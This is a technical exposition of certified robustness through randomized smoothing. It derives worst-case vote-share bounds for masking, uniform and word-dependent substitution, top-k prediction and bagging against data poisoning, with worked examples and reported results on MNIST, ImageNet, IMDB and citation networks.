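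The proof is short and needs only the law of total probability. It also shows that any other label's vote share can rise by at most Δ, so if the winner has clean vote share p and the runner-up has q, the prediction is safe when p − q > 2Δ. This is the test for more than two labels from the previous section, applied to masking noise. It does not raise the limit on Δ, which must be below 1/2 even when p = 1 and q = 0.

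The short proof leaves open whether a cleverer argument could give a larger radius. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022) answered this in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations*, using the three regions and the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They construct a base classifier that gives the winning label to every clean-only copy and to just enough shared copies to reach p. It gives the runner-up's label to every attacked-only copy and to enough of the remaining shared copies to reach q. At any number of changes beyond the certified radius, the original label loses or ties, so the certificate is black-box tight.

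With random subsets, the worst-case base classifier never has to answer at random. Every copy of the input has probability 1/C(n, k), so a deterministic classifier's vote share p is a whole multiple of 1/C(n, k). The worst-case classifier can therefore match p exactly by voting for the class on a whole number of copies.

The same fact lets us slightly improve bounds estimated by sampling. We can round a lower bound on p up to the next multiple of 1/C(n, k), and round an upper bound on a rival's share down. For example, if each copy of a five-word sentence shows only one word, vote shares are multiples of 0.2, and Δ = 0.2 for one changed word. A lower bound of 0.65 on p is too low for a certificate, since 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, but rounding it up to 0.8 gives one, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 is above 0.5.

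With so few copies, one would simply count all the votes. For 20 words with five visible, rounding adds at most 0.00006, and Jia and colleagues found the difference negligible on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Estimating the runner-up's share separately helped more, raising certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.0% to 63.6% with 50 visible pixels and an attacker who may change five. Rounding also requires a deterministic base classifier, because one with random outputs can have any vote share.

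### Staying among the top few labels

Many services return several labels, such as the three most likely ones, and we may only need the correct label to stay on the list. Let m be the length of the list. (The k in the title of Jia and colleagues' paper is this number, not the number of visible positions.)

To push a label off the list, the attacker must make m rivals match or overtake it. The attacked-only copies have total probability Δ, and each copy votes for only one label, so the rivals must share Δ. Levine and Feizi's proof bounds each label separately, which would allow every rival to gain the full Δ, whereas Jia and colleagues bound the rivals jointly.

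Suppose the correct label has 0.60 of the clean vote, its rivals have 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and Δ = 0.25. Under attack, the correct label keeps at least 0.35, but the strongest rival could reach 0.45, so the correct label might lose first place. It could drop out of the top two only if two rivals both matched or exceeded its share. The two strongest rivals start with a combined 0.30 and can gain at most 0.25 between them, so the weaker one ends with at most half of 0.55, or 0.275. This is below 0.35, so the correct label is certified to stay in the top two.

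In general, take the m rivals with the largest clean shares. For each t from 1 to m, let S_t be the sum of the t smallest shares among them. The label stays on the list if

p − Δ > min over t of (S_t + Δ)/t.

The right-hand side uses the fact that the smallest of several numbers cannot exceed their average. We need to try every t because a rival with a large clean share may already be far ahead, and including it would only raise the average. In the example, t = 1 gives 0.35 and t = 2 gives 0.275. For m = 1, the condition is again p − q > 2Δ.

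For m > 1, Jia and colleagues prove that the radius is within one of the best possible. The worst case would split the attacked-only copies among several rivals so that they tie, but the copies may not divide evenly. The proof covers any remainder by giving the attacker one extra position.

On ImageNet, masking all but 1,000 pixels gave a certificate that the correct label stays in the top three for 69.2% of images when five pixels are altered. Converting a top-three certificate from Gaussian noise into a number of pixels gave only 9.0%, because an attacker who can change a pixel completely can move the image a long way in Euclidean distance.

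### The blank symbol and the positions

The three-region count relies on being able to tell from a copy which positions are hidden. This fails if the blank symbol can also occur as an ordinary word. Suppose the noise keeps three words of "I really like the movie" and writes "the" over the others, and the attacker replaces "really" with "the". The clean sentence yields "I the like the the" only by keeping words 1, 3 and 4. The attacked sentence yields it by keeping either those words or words 1, 2 and 3, so the copy's ratio is 2, which is not one of the three values we allowed.

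The formula gives Δ = 0.6 for one change, so the worst-case vote share at p = 1 is 0.4. For this attack, the exact value is 0.7. An attacker who writes "truly" instead can still bring the vote share down to 0.4, so a single calculation no longer describes every attack of the same size.

Dropping the hidden words, so that the base classifier receives a shorter text, causes a similar problem. If the noise keeps two words of "very very good" and the attacker changes the first word to "not", either sentence can produce the copy "very good". This copy has probability 2/3 under the clean sentence and 1/3 under the attacked one, a ratio of one half. At p = 0.8, the exact worst case for this attack is 0.233, while the formula gives 0.133.

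The formula is still a valid lower bound if we fill the blanks in a masked copy with "the" or delete them. We can make either change to a masked copy before classifying it, so a base classifier for the altered copies is also a base classifier for masked copies, and the bound applies to it. The bound may not be tight, though, because the worst classifier for masked copies may rely on information that the change removes.

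A distinct blank also makes the copies easier to classify. Levine and Feizi create one by representing a grey pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0). When they instead used the average shade of the training images as the blank, accuracy on MNIST fell only from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median radius from 8 to 7. Few real pixels have the average shade, so the network could still detect which pixels were hidden.

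### Random subsets of training examples

The same count applies when the attacker tampers with the training data rather than the input. Bagging trains many models on random samples of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. We can treat the training set as the input, with one position per example. The base classifier is then the whole process of training a model on a sample and labelling one fixed test item.

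Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived the certificate for samples of k examples drawn *with* replacement, so that the same example can appear twice. If the attacker modifies r of the n examples, each draw avoids them with probability 1 − r/n. The draws are independent, so

Δ = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k.

For n = 20 and k = 5, this gives 0.226, 0.410 and 0.556 for one, two and three modified examples. These values are lower than those for draws without replacement because repeated draws leave fewer distinct examples in a sample.

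An attacker who can add or delete examples changes the size of the training set, and with it the ratio of the shared samples. Each ordered sample has probability 1/n^k under the clean set and 1/n′^k under an attacked set of n′ examples. The shared region therefore has ratio (n/n′)^k instead of 1. If u of the original examples remain unaltered, the worst-case vote share is

(n/n′)^k × (p − 1 + (u/n)^k),

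or 0 if this is negative.

With n = 20, k = 5 and p = 0.9, deleting one example can lower the vote share to 0.871 at worst, adding one to 0.705, and modifying one to 0.674. Deletion does the least damage because the attacker contributes no samples. A modification combines a deletion and an addition. Jia, Cao and Gong found the same order in their experiments, with certified accuracy highest against deletions and lowest against modifications.

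On MNIST they trained 1,000 networks, each on a sample of 100 digits from a training set of 60,000. Certified accuracy was 91.1% against an attacker who may modify, delete or add 100 examples in any combination. If all 100 changes are modifications, Δ is 0.154, so a vote share of 0.654 is enough to certify a prediction. With this sample size, the certificate can cover at most 414 modified examples.

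*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of drawing the samples: with replacement, without replacement, and by including each example independently with probability k/n. With samples of about 10 from 13,007 examples, independent selection needed the smallest lead over the runner-up and drawing without replacement needed the largest. With samples of about 1,000 from 50,000, all three needed almost the same lead.

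For modifications, the overlap probability is (1 − k/n)^r under independent selection and (1 − r/n)^k when drawing with replacement. The first is larger when r > k and smaller when r < k, and drawing without replacement never gives a larger overlap than either. Independent selection therefore suits tiny samples and large attacks, as in the first of those comparisons. In the 20-example case, where k = 5 and r is at most 3, drawing with replacement gives the lowest Δ.

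In all three schemes, chance determines how many samples contain a given example. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) derives an upper limit on the poisoning that ordinary bagging can tolerate and proposes assigning examples to samples with a hash function instead, to restrict each example's influence.

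## Certificates for uniform substitution

Masking produces only three regions because a visible word shows which input it came from. Uniform substitution produces more regions, but its likelihood ratios are all positive and finite because any word in a copy may be a random replacement.

### One altered position

Suppose the input is a list of star ratings for a product, each from 1 to 5, so the vocabulary size is V = 5. The base classifier labels the list "recommended" or "not recommended". With β = 0.4, the noise keeps each rating with probability 0.6 and changes it to each of the four other ratings with probability α = β/(V − 1) = 0.1.

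An attacker changes one rating from 5 to 1. At that position, a noisy copy shows the original rating, the attacker's rating or one of the three others:

| Rating in the copy | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (original) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| 2, 3 or 4 (third item) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 (attacker's) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

The worst base classifier fills these regions from the top. If p = 0.9, it accepts every copy that shows a 5, 2, 3 or 4, and its vote share under attack is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. To reach 0.5, it must also accept some copies that show a 1. These are six times as likely under attack as on the clean input, so the missing 0.1 requires only 0.1/6 ≈ 0.0167 of clean vote share. A certificate for one changed rating therefore needs p > 0.9167.

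### Why the other positions drop out

The table does not mention the rest of the list. Suppose the clean list is 5, 4, 2 and the attacked list is 1, 4, 2. The noise treats each position independently, so the probability of a copy is a product with one factor per position. For the copy 5, 3, 2, the products are

clean: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.036

attacked: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006.

The last two factors are the same in both lines because the two lists agree at those positions. They cancel in the ratio, which is 1/6, as in the table.

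They also don't affect the total probability of each region. The region with ratio 1/6 contains every copy with a 5 in the first position, whatever the other two positions contain. The probabilities of all possible contents of those two positions add up to 1, so the region's clean probability is 0.6. A list of 3,000 ratings would give the same three regions with the same probabilities.

The length of the input can still affect p, since a classifier may do better with more ratings. But once p is known, the worst-case vote share depends only on r, β and V.

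### Several altered positions

With r altered positions, each one multiplies the ratio by 1/6, 1 or 6. Let D be the number of altered positions that show the attacker's item minus the number that show the original. The ratio is then 6^D, or in general

ratio = ((1 − β)/α)^D.

D can be any whole number from −r to r, so there are 2r + 1 distinct ratios.

To find the probability of each region, suppose that a altered positions show the original item, b show the attacker's and c show a third item, with a + b + c = r. A given position shows some third item with probability (V − 2)α = β − α. The counts follow a multinomial distribution, so under the clean input this combination has probability

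r!/(a! b! c!) × (1 − β)^a × α^b × (β − α)^c.

Adding up the combinations with the same b − a gives the probability of each region. For two changed ratings:

| D | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1/36 |
| −1 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 36 |

The attacked column is the clean column in reverse, because swapping the two inputs changes the sign of D. The first three regions have a total attacked probability of 0.28. The remaining 0.22 needed to reach 0.5 comes from the region D = 1 and corresponds to 0.22/6 ≈ 0.0367 of clean probability. The threshold is therefore 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.0367 = 0.9667.

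We can build the table for each r from the previous one. A further altered position lowers D by 1 with probability 0.6, leaves it unchanged with probability 0.3 and raises it by 1 with probability 0.1. For example, the clean probability of D = 0 with three changed ratings is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.135. Continuing in this way gives the following thresholds:

| Changed ratings r | Distinct ratios | p must exceed |
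| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9167 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.9667 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.9911 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9956 |

A vote share of 0.97 gives a certified radius of 2. Every threshold is below 1, so the radius has no ceiling like the one under masking. But the share of copies that the base classifier may label differently falls quickly, from one in 12 at a radius of 1 to fewer than one in 227 at a radius of 4.

### The same masses, counted by mismatches

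Chen and colleagues instead group the copies by i, the number of altered positions where the copy differs from the clean input, and j, the number where it differs from the attacked input. In the notation above, i = r − a and j = r − b. At every altered position, the copy differs from at least one of the two inputs, so i + j ≥ r.

To count the ways of filling the altered positions, choose the r − i positions that match the clean input. From the other i, choose the r − j that match the attacked input. Each of the remaining i + j − r positions can show any of V − 2 third items. Each such filling has clean probability α^i (1 − β)^(r−i), so the clean probability of the group is

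v(i, j) = C(r, i) × C(i, r − j) × (V − 2)^(i+j−r) × α^i × (1 − β)^(r−i).

The group's likelihood ratio is (α/(1 − β))^(j−i), and its attacked probability is v(j, i).

Two changed ratings give six groups. Their masses are v(0, 2) = 0.36, v(1, 2) = 0.36, v(1, 1) = 0.12, v(2, 2) = 0.09, v(2, 1) = 0.06 and v(2, 0) = 0.01, which add up to 1. The groups (1, 1) and (2, 2) both have ratio 1, and their total probability of 0.21 matches the row D = 0 in the earlier table.

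A third item must differ from both the original and the attacker's, so there are V − 2 choices for it. Writing V − 1 is an easy mistake, and it would make the masses in the example add up to 1.21.

If V = 2, as for black-and-white pixels, no third item exists. The factor (V − 2)^(i+j−r) is then 1 when i + j = r (with 0⁰ read as 1) and 0 otherwise, so only r + 1 ratios remain.

### From billions of regions to a handful

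The first computation of these bounds was much slower. Lee and colleagues also grouped copies by the number of mismatches with each input, but they counted mismatches over all n positions. All copies in one of their regions have the same clean probability as well as the same ratio, so the region's total probability is the number of copies times the probability of one. However, this grouping splits copies with the same ratio across many regions.

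In the three-rating list with one change, their method gives nine regions. The copies with ratio 1/6 fall into three of these, depending on whether the noise replaced none, one or both of the unaltered ratings. These three regions have clean probabilities of 0.216, 0.288 and 0.096, which add up to 0.6.

There can be up to (n + 1)² regions. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image with three colour values per pixel has n = 150,528, so the limit is about 23 billion. For small r there are far fewer, because the two mismatch counts can differ by at most r. If one value is altered (r = 1), there are 3n regions, or about 450,000. Each region can contain an enormous number of copies, and Lee and colleagues counted them with exact integers, so the computation took about four days for each noise level and radius.

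Bojchevski and colleagues removed the dependence on n by considering only the altered positions, which gives exactly 2r + 1 regions for any input length or vocabulary size. There are more regions when the replacement probability depends on the item. The regions don't have to be sorted, because the ratio rises with D. On ImageNet the calculation took 2.5 milliseconds. Certified accuracy was 54% for one changed colour value and 18% for seven, the same as in the four-day calculation.

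Lee and colleagues' method is slow and needs a new table of thresholds for every input length, and texts vary in length. It also becomes impractical for networks. A citation network of 2,810 papers has about 7.9 million possible links, counting both directions, so the upper bound on the number of regions is about 6 × 10¹³.

With the faster method, estimating p takes most of the time. Bojchevski and colleagues needed about half a second to certify each paper's label in such a network, and spent most of it classifying random copies.

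### Comparison with a Gaussian certificate

For black-and-white images, one could use Gaussian noise instead. If each pixel is written as 0 or 1, two images that differ in r pixels are a Euclidean distance of √r apart, so the Gaussian certificate covers r changed pixels when √r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Lee and colleagues compared the two certificates on the same classifier. Adding Gaussian noise to a pixel and rounding the result to 0 or 1 flips the pixel with a fixed probability. This is uniform substitution with V = 2, so both certificates apply, with the same p, to a base classifier that receives only the rounded pixels.

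The certificate for discrete noise is never weaker here. The Gaussian bound allows for a worst-case classifier that uses the exact noisy values, while the discrete bound considers only classifiers that see rounded ones. With σ ≈ 0.594, one pixel in five flips, and the thresholds are:

| Changed pixels r | p needed, discrete certificate | p needed, Gaussian certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.954 |
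| 2 | 0.969 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

A vote share of 0.98 gives a radius of 2 with the discrete certificate and 1 with the Gaussian one.

Lee and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits converted to black and white. The mean certified radius was 3.456 pixels with the discrete certificate and 1.799 with the Gaussian one, and certified accuracy at a radius of 4 was 52.4% and 11.9%, respectively. Both certificates used the same base classifier and votes, so the whole difference comes from the derivation.

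A model trained on unrounded Gaussian noise did better with the Gaussian certificate, but its mean radius of 2.378 was still below 3.456. On ImageNet, where each method had its own network, the best certified accuracy for one changed colour value was 53.8% with substitution and 37.2% with Gaussian noise. For seven changed values, it was 17.6% with substitution and 13.8% with Gaussian noise.

### Comparison with masking at equal vote share

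With β = 0.4, masking cannot certify even one changed rating, because its worst-case vote share is at most 0.4. Substitution with the same β can certify four if p is high enough.

Chen and colleagues prove that this ordering holds whenever β ≤ 1 − 1/V. For the same p and β, the certified radius under substitution is then at least as large as under independent masking. Their proof shows how to turn masked copies into substituted ones without knowing the input.

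In the ratings example, the recipe fills each blank with a rating drawn uniformly from all five. It keeps each visible rating with probability 5/6 and otherwise replaces it with a rating drawn uniformly from all five. A particular wrong rating then appears with probability (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6)/5 = 0.1 and the original rating with probability 0.6, exactly as in uniform substitution.

We can apply the recipe before classifying, just as we could fill the blanks with "the", so any base classifier for substituted copies also gives one for masked copies. The worst case for masking is therefore at least as bad as the worst case for substitution.

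For other values of β and V, the probability of keeping a visible item is 1 − α/(1 − β). If β is above 1 − 1/V, this is negative and the recipe fails. When β equals 1 − 1/V, which is 0.8 in the example, the noise produces each of the five ratings with probability 0.2, whatever the input. The copies then carry no information about the input, so no attack can change the vote.

Masking can be better when β is well above the limit. At β = 1, masking hides everything, so the attack has no effect and ρ_1(p) = p. Substitution at this β always replaces the rating with a different one, so a copy that shows a 5 cannot have come from a 5. The worst-case vote share for one change is then p − 0.25, or 0 if this is negative. For text, V is so large that almost every value of β satisfies the condition.

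Substitution's advantage over masking can matter when p is very close to 1. Bojchevski and colleagues certified 18% of ImageNet photographs against seven changes by replacing each colour value with probability 0.8. With V = 256, the two-label test requires p > 0.9986 to certify seven changes. Masking with β = 0.8 can certify at most three.

### What happens in a large vocabulary

The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. The noise produces the attacker's word from the clean input with probability α = β/(V − 1). With 10,000 words and β = 0.4, this happens in about one of every 25,000 copies. A copy that contains the attacker's word therefore almost certainly came from the attacked input, much as under masking.

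The table gives the p needed to certify one changed word:

| Noise | β = 0.4 | β = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution, V = 5 | 0.9167 | 0.5625 |
| Substitution, V = 50 | 0.9932 | 0.7347 |
| Substitution, V = 10,000 | 0.99997 | 0.7499 |
| Masking | impossible | 0.7500 |

When β is at least one half, the threshold for one change is 3/2 − β − α under substitution and 3/2 − β under masking, a difference of α.

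Chen and colleagues prove that the substitution bound converges to the masking bound as V grows, for any fixed p below 1 and any r. The proof uses two groups of copies. In the first, at least one altered position shows its original word and none shows the attacker's. This group's clean probability approaches 1 − β^r and its attacked probability approaches 0, so it becomes the clean-only region of masking. In the second, every altered position shows a third word. This group's probability approaches β^r under both inputs, as in the shared region. Consider a classifier that assigns the class to copies in the first group, then to copies in the second, until its clean vote share is p. Its attacked vote share approaches p − (1 − β^r), or 0 if this is negative, which is the masking bound. The substitution bound is never lower than the masking bound, so it converges to the same value.

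The limit does not apply at p = 1, where substitution guarantees a vote share of 1 for every finite vocabulary. ρ_r(p) therefore becomes extremely steep near p = 1. For one change with β = 0.4 and V = 10,000, it stays below 0.4001 until p is about 0.99996 and then rises to 1 with a slope of about 15,000. A classifier can benefit from this rise only if it almost never errs on a noisy copy, which is unlikely when the noise replaces 40% of the words in a sentence at random.

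### Why masking often certifies more in practice

The measured radii seem to contradict the theorem. When Levine and Feizi compared their masking results with Lee and colleagues' substitution results, the median certified radius on MNIST was 8 for masking and 4 for substitution. On ImageNet, it was 16 for masking and 1 for substitution.

These experiments do not contradict the theorem, because it compares the two kinds of noise at the same p and the same β, and here both values differed.

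Masking can give a higher p because it shows the base classifier which parts of the copy are genuine. Under substitution, the base classifier has to infer which words or pixels the noise has replaced. That uncertainty weakens the worst-case classifier, so the bound is better for a given p, but it also makes the base classifier's task harder.

Levine and Feizi estimate the size of this effect for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. If substitution keeps each value with probability 0.1, certifying one change requires p > 0.596. Masking has the same requirement if it leaves 14,521 values (9.6%) visible. They then calculate how much a copy reveals about the original, assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. Each visible value in a masked copy provides 8 bits, for a total of 116,168. A substituted copy provides only about 50,590 bits, even though it contains slightly more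 genuine values on average.

Real photographs are far from uniformly random, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Chen and colleagues' tests of safety detectors give more direct evidence, because they used the same β for both kinds of noise. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so the two bounds are almost identical for a given p, and any clear difference in radius has to come from p. The average certified radii at β = 0.1 were:

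| Model used as detector | Masking | Substitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Masking was clearly ahead only for Llama-3-8B. With that model and β = 0.25, the gap was larger for requests written twice (4.20 against 3.26) than for requests written five times (6.84 against 6.62). So masking tends to leave the classifier with a higher p, but in these tests the effect was far smaller than the gap between the two image experiments.

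Much of the gap on images comes from the noise levels. Each research group chose the best of the settings it had tried, and the useful settings differ greatly between the two methods. The best MNIST result for masking came from hiding 94% of the pixels. Substitution has to change a much smaller share of black-and-white pixels, because flipping half of them at random already destroys all the information.

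We can instead compare the two at settings that require the same vote share. With 45 of 784 pixels visible, masking needs a vote share of about 0.88 to certify eight changes. Substitution on black-and-white pixels needs the same share if it flips about 39.5% of them. If every pixel were equally likely to be black or white, a masked copy would reveal 45 bits about the original, and a substituted copy about 25. At this radius, then, masking again gives the base classifier more information.

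The ImageNet comparison also uses two different units. Lee and colleagues counted each colour value as a separate position, so their median radius of 1 covers a change to one colour channel of one pixel. Levine and Feizi's radius of 16 covers changes to all three channels of 16 pixels. Comparing the two radii directly therefore understates the advantage of masking. Differences in sampling do not explain the gap, because Levine and Feizi repeated their certification with Lee and colleagues' sample sizes and confidence level, and the medians stayed the same.

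Masking does not certify a larger radius than substitution on every dataset. Bojchevski and colleagues compared the two on Cora-ML, a citation network in which a list of 2,879 zeros and ones records which words appear in each paper. They set each kind of noise about as high as they could while keeping accuracy reasonable, flipping 10% of the entries for substitution and hiding 80% of them for masking. The average certified radius was 2.03 for substitution and 2.01 for masking.

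## Certificates when the noise depends on the word

Uniform substitution can turn "really good film" into "really carpet film", which makes the base classifier's task needlessly hard. Noise that replaces "good" only with similar words, such as "decent" or "fine", preserves more of the meaning. But it breaks the symmetry between words. Changing "good" may now do more damage than changing "film", so one calculation no longer covers every attack of the same size.

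### Overlapping substitution sets

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives every word its own *substitution set*, a list of similar words that includes the word itself. The noise replaces each word independently with a member of its set, chosen uniformly. The attacker may replace a word only with one of its synonyms from a fixed table. Without this restriction, the attacker could choose a word whose set shares no words with the original word's set, and the worst-case vote share would be 0.

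Suppose every substitution set has ten members and the attacker replaces "good" with "decent". If the two words' sets share six members, a noisy copy of the clean sentence has one of the shared words in that position with probability 0.6. The attacked sentence produces such a copy with the same probability as the clean one, so the copy's likelihood ratio is 1. All other copies of the clean sentence have ratio 0. The regions are therefore the same as for masking, except that the two sentences can produce the same copy because the sets overlap rather than because the noise hides the altered word.

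Write P_x for the substitution set of the word x. The overlap between x and its replacement x′ is

|P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|.

When the attacker alters several words, a copy is shared only if every altered position shows a word from both sets. The noise treats positions independently, so the overlap probability of the two sentences is the product of the overlaps of the altered words. Unaltered words have overlap 1 and drop out. The worst-case vote share for this attack is

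max(0, p − Δ), where Δ = 1 − (product of the overlaps).

The attacker wants the product to be as small as possible. For each word, the best replacement is the synonym with the smallest overlap. With a budget of r changes, the attacker replaces the r words where this smallest overlap is lowest. This attack is the worst for every value of p, because p − Δ falls as Δ rises.

Suppose the words in "really good film" have smallest overlaps of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. An attacker who can change one word replaces "good", so Δ = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An attacker who can change two words also replaces "really", so Δ = 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. A vote share of 0.95 can fall to 0.55 after one change and to 0.43 after two, so the certified radius is 1. No vote share is high enough to certify a radius of 2, because even a share of 1 can fall to 0.48.

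A single number r doesn't show the large differences between words here. If p = 0.8, the sentence has no certified radius because changing "good" could lower the vote share to 0.4, even though changing "film" could lower it only to 0.7. The thresholds also depend on the words in each sentence, so inputs of the same length can no longer share one table.

Ye and colleagues prove that the bound is black-box tight, using the same kind of worst classifier as for masking.

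### Sets of different sizes

The calculation above assumed that the two substitution sets have the same size. Now suppose that "good" has a set of ten words and the attacker can choose between two synonyms:

| Replacement | Size of its set | Words shared with "good" | Overlap | Worst-case vote share at p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| decent | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| nice | 20 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.375 |

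"Nice" has the larger overlap but lowers the worst-case vote more. The clean sentence produces each shared word with probability 1/10 and the attacked sentence produces it with probability 1/20, so the shared region has ratio 1/2. The worst classifier gets 0.2 of its vote from clean-only copies, which the attacked sentence never produces. The other 0.75 comes from shared copies and shrinks to 0.375 under attack. The formula p − Δ would give 0.75 and wrongly certify the sentence against this replacement.

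When several words are altered, the ratio on the shared region is the product of |P_x|/|P_x′| over those words. The worst-case vote share is this ratio times max(0, p − Δ). If the attacker's words have smaller sets, the ratio is above 1, so p − Δ is still a valid lower bound but is lower than necessary.

The worst replacement now depends on p. At p = 0.5, "decent" lowers the vote share to 0.1 and "nice" only to 0.15, but above p = 0.6 "nice" is worse. Ranking words by overlap is therefore no longer enough to find the worst replacement. A simple remedy is to divide the number of shared words by the size of the larger set before taking the product. For "nice", this gives 8/20 = 0.4 and a bound of 0.35, which is valid but slightly below the exact 0.375.

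Ye and colleagues derive the unequal ratio in their appendix, but their theorem assumes that a word and each of its synonyms have substitution sets of equal size. They build the sets to ensure this. Starting from a word, they follow chains of synonyms and collect every word they can reach into a family. The substitution set consists of the K members most similar to the starting word, or the whole family if it has fewer than K members. Two synonyms always belong to the same family, so their sets either both have size K or are the same smaller set.

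The small families are also the reason the method can certify long texts. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word that has a synonym. If 70 words in a film review each had an overlap of 0.99, the product would be 0.495 and no certificate would be possible. But when two synonyms have the same set, their overlap is 1, and swapping them does not change the distribution of noisy copies.

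Increasing K makes more families small enough for this, but it also makes the noise stronger. With a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, Ye and colleagues measured:

| Set size K | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At K = 1,000 the two accuracies are nearly equal, because the noise hides almost all differences between synonyms. With K = 100 and the language model BERT as the base classifier, certified accuracy rose to 87.35%. An unprotected BERT model had 91% accuracy on clean reviews and 20.1% under an existing synonym attack. These figures cover only replacements in the synonym table, so we cannot compare them directly with certificates against arbitrary word changes.

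The members of a set need not be equally likely. *Text-CRS* (2023) calls uniform choice among synonyms unrealistic and uses probabilities that fall in steps as the words become less similar. The exponential mechanism from differential privacy can also favour similar words. The sorting argument still applies, but the ratio now varies among the shared copies.

For example, let the noise turn "good" into "good", "fine" or "nice" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and turn "fine" into the same three words with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the attacker replaces "good" with "fine", the ratios are 0.6 for "good", 1 for "nice" and 5/3 for "fine". At p = 0.9, the worst-case vote share is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 5/3 ≈ 0.833. With uniform choice, it would stay at 0.9, because both words have the same set of substitutes. But the unequal noise leaves "good" in place half the time instead of a third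 of the time, which may raise p.

### Different noise for ones and zeros

For binary data, the noise can also depend on an entry's current value. In the Cora-ML citation network, the average paper contains only about 51 of the 2,879 listed words, so nearly all its entries are zeros. Flipping each entry with probability 0.1 removes about five of these words and adds about 283 others.

Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities, p₋ for turning a one into a zero and p₊ for turning a zero into a one. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, the noise removes about 30 words from a typical paper and adds about 28. They call it sparsity-aware because it accounts for how rare the ones are.

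Suppose the attacker makes r_a additions (zeros changed to ones) and r_d deletions (ones changed to zeros). As with uniform substitution, the unaltered positions cancel. Let q be the number of altered positions where the noisy copy differs from the clean input. The following table shows the probabilities at one altered position:

| Attack | Copy | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Ratio |
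| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | matches clean (0) | 1 − p₊ | p₋ | p₋/(1 − p₊) |
| Addition | differs (1) | p₊ | 1 − p₋ | (1 − p₋)/p₊ |
| Deletion | matches clean (1) | 1 − p₋ | p₊ | p₊/(1 − p₋) |
| Deletion | differs (0) | p₋ | 1 − p₊ | (1 − p₊)/p₋ |

Moving from a match to a difference multiplies the ratio by the same factor in both cases, (1 − p₊)(1 − p₋)/(p₊p₋). It therefore doesn't matter which altered positions differ from the clean input, only how many. Since q can be any whole number from 0 to r_a + r_d, there are r_a + r_d + 1 regions, with

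ratio(q) = ((1 − p₋)/p₊)^(q − r_d) × ((1 − p₊)/p₋)^(q − r_a).

Bojchevski and colleagues give the inverse of this expression, in line with their convention.

Under the clean input, q is the number of successes in r_a trials with success probability p₊ and r_d trials with success probability p₋. It follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution generalized to trials with different success probabilities. Under the attacked input, the two success probabilities are 1 − p₋ and 1 − p₊, respectively. We can compute both distributions by adding one position at a time.

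For one addition and one deletion, with p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, the regions are:

| q | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 | 1/66 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.396 | 66 |

The first region contributes 0.006 to the attacked vote share, and the remaining 0.494 needed to reach one half comes from the second. The threshold is therefore 0.396 + 0.494 = 0.89. The same calculation for other attacks gives:

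| Attack | p must exceed, p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6 | p must exceed, both 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One deletion | 0.697 | 0.944 |
| One addition | 0.825 | 0.944 |
| Two deletions | 0.816 | 0.994 |
| One of each | 0.890 | 0.994 |
| Two additions | 0.986 | 0.994 |

Deletions are easier to certify because the noise itself removes most of the ones, so a missing word reveals little. An added word is easier to detect, because the noise adds any particular word in only one copy out of 100. To certify an L0 budget of 2, p has to exceed 0.986, the largest of the three thresholds for two changes.

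On Cora-ML, masking and a single flip probability gave average radii of about 2. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, Bojchevski and colleagues certified 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions on average. Raising p₋ to 0.8 increased these averages to 12.65 and 4.94. Each average is for an attacker who only deletes or only adds, so the gain against an attacker who can do both is smaller than the deletion figures suggest.

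If p₊ = 0, the noise can only delete 1s, so the clean and attacked inputs can produce the same noisy copy only if the noise deletes every 1 that appears in just one of them. Against r_a additions alone, the worst-case vote share is p × p₋^(r_a). With p₋ = 0.8, this is at most 0.512 for three additions and 0.41 for four, so no certificate can cover more than three. Against r_d deletions alone, the worst-case share is 1 − (1 − p)/p₋^(r_d), or 0 if this is negative, and the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. The measured average radii were 2.14 additions and 18.66 deletions.

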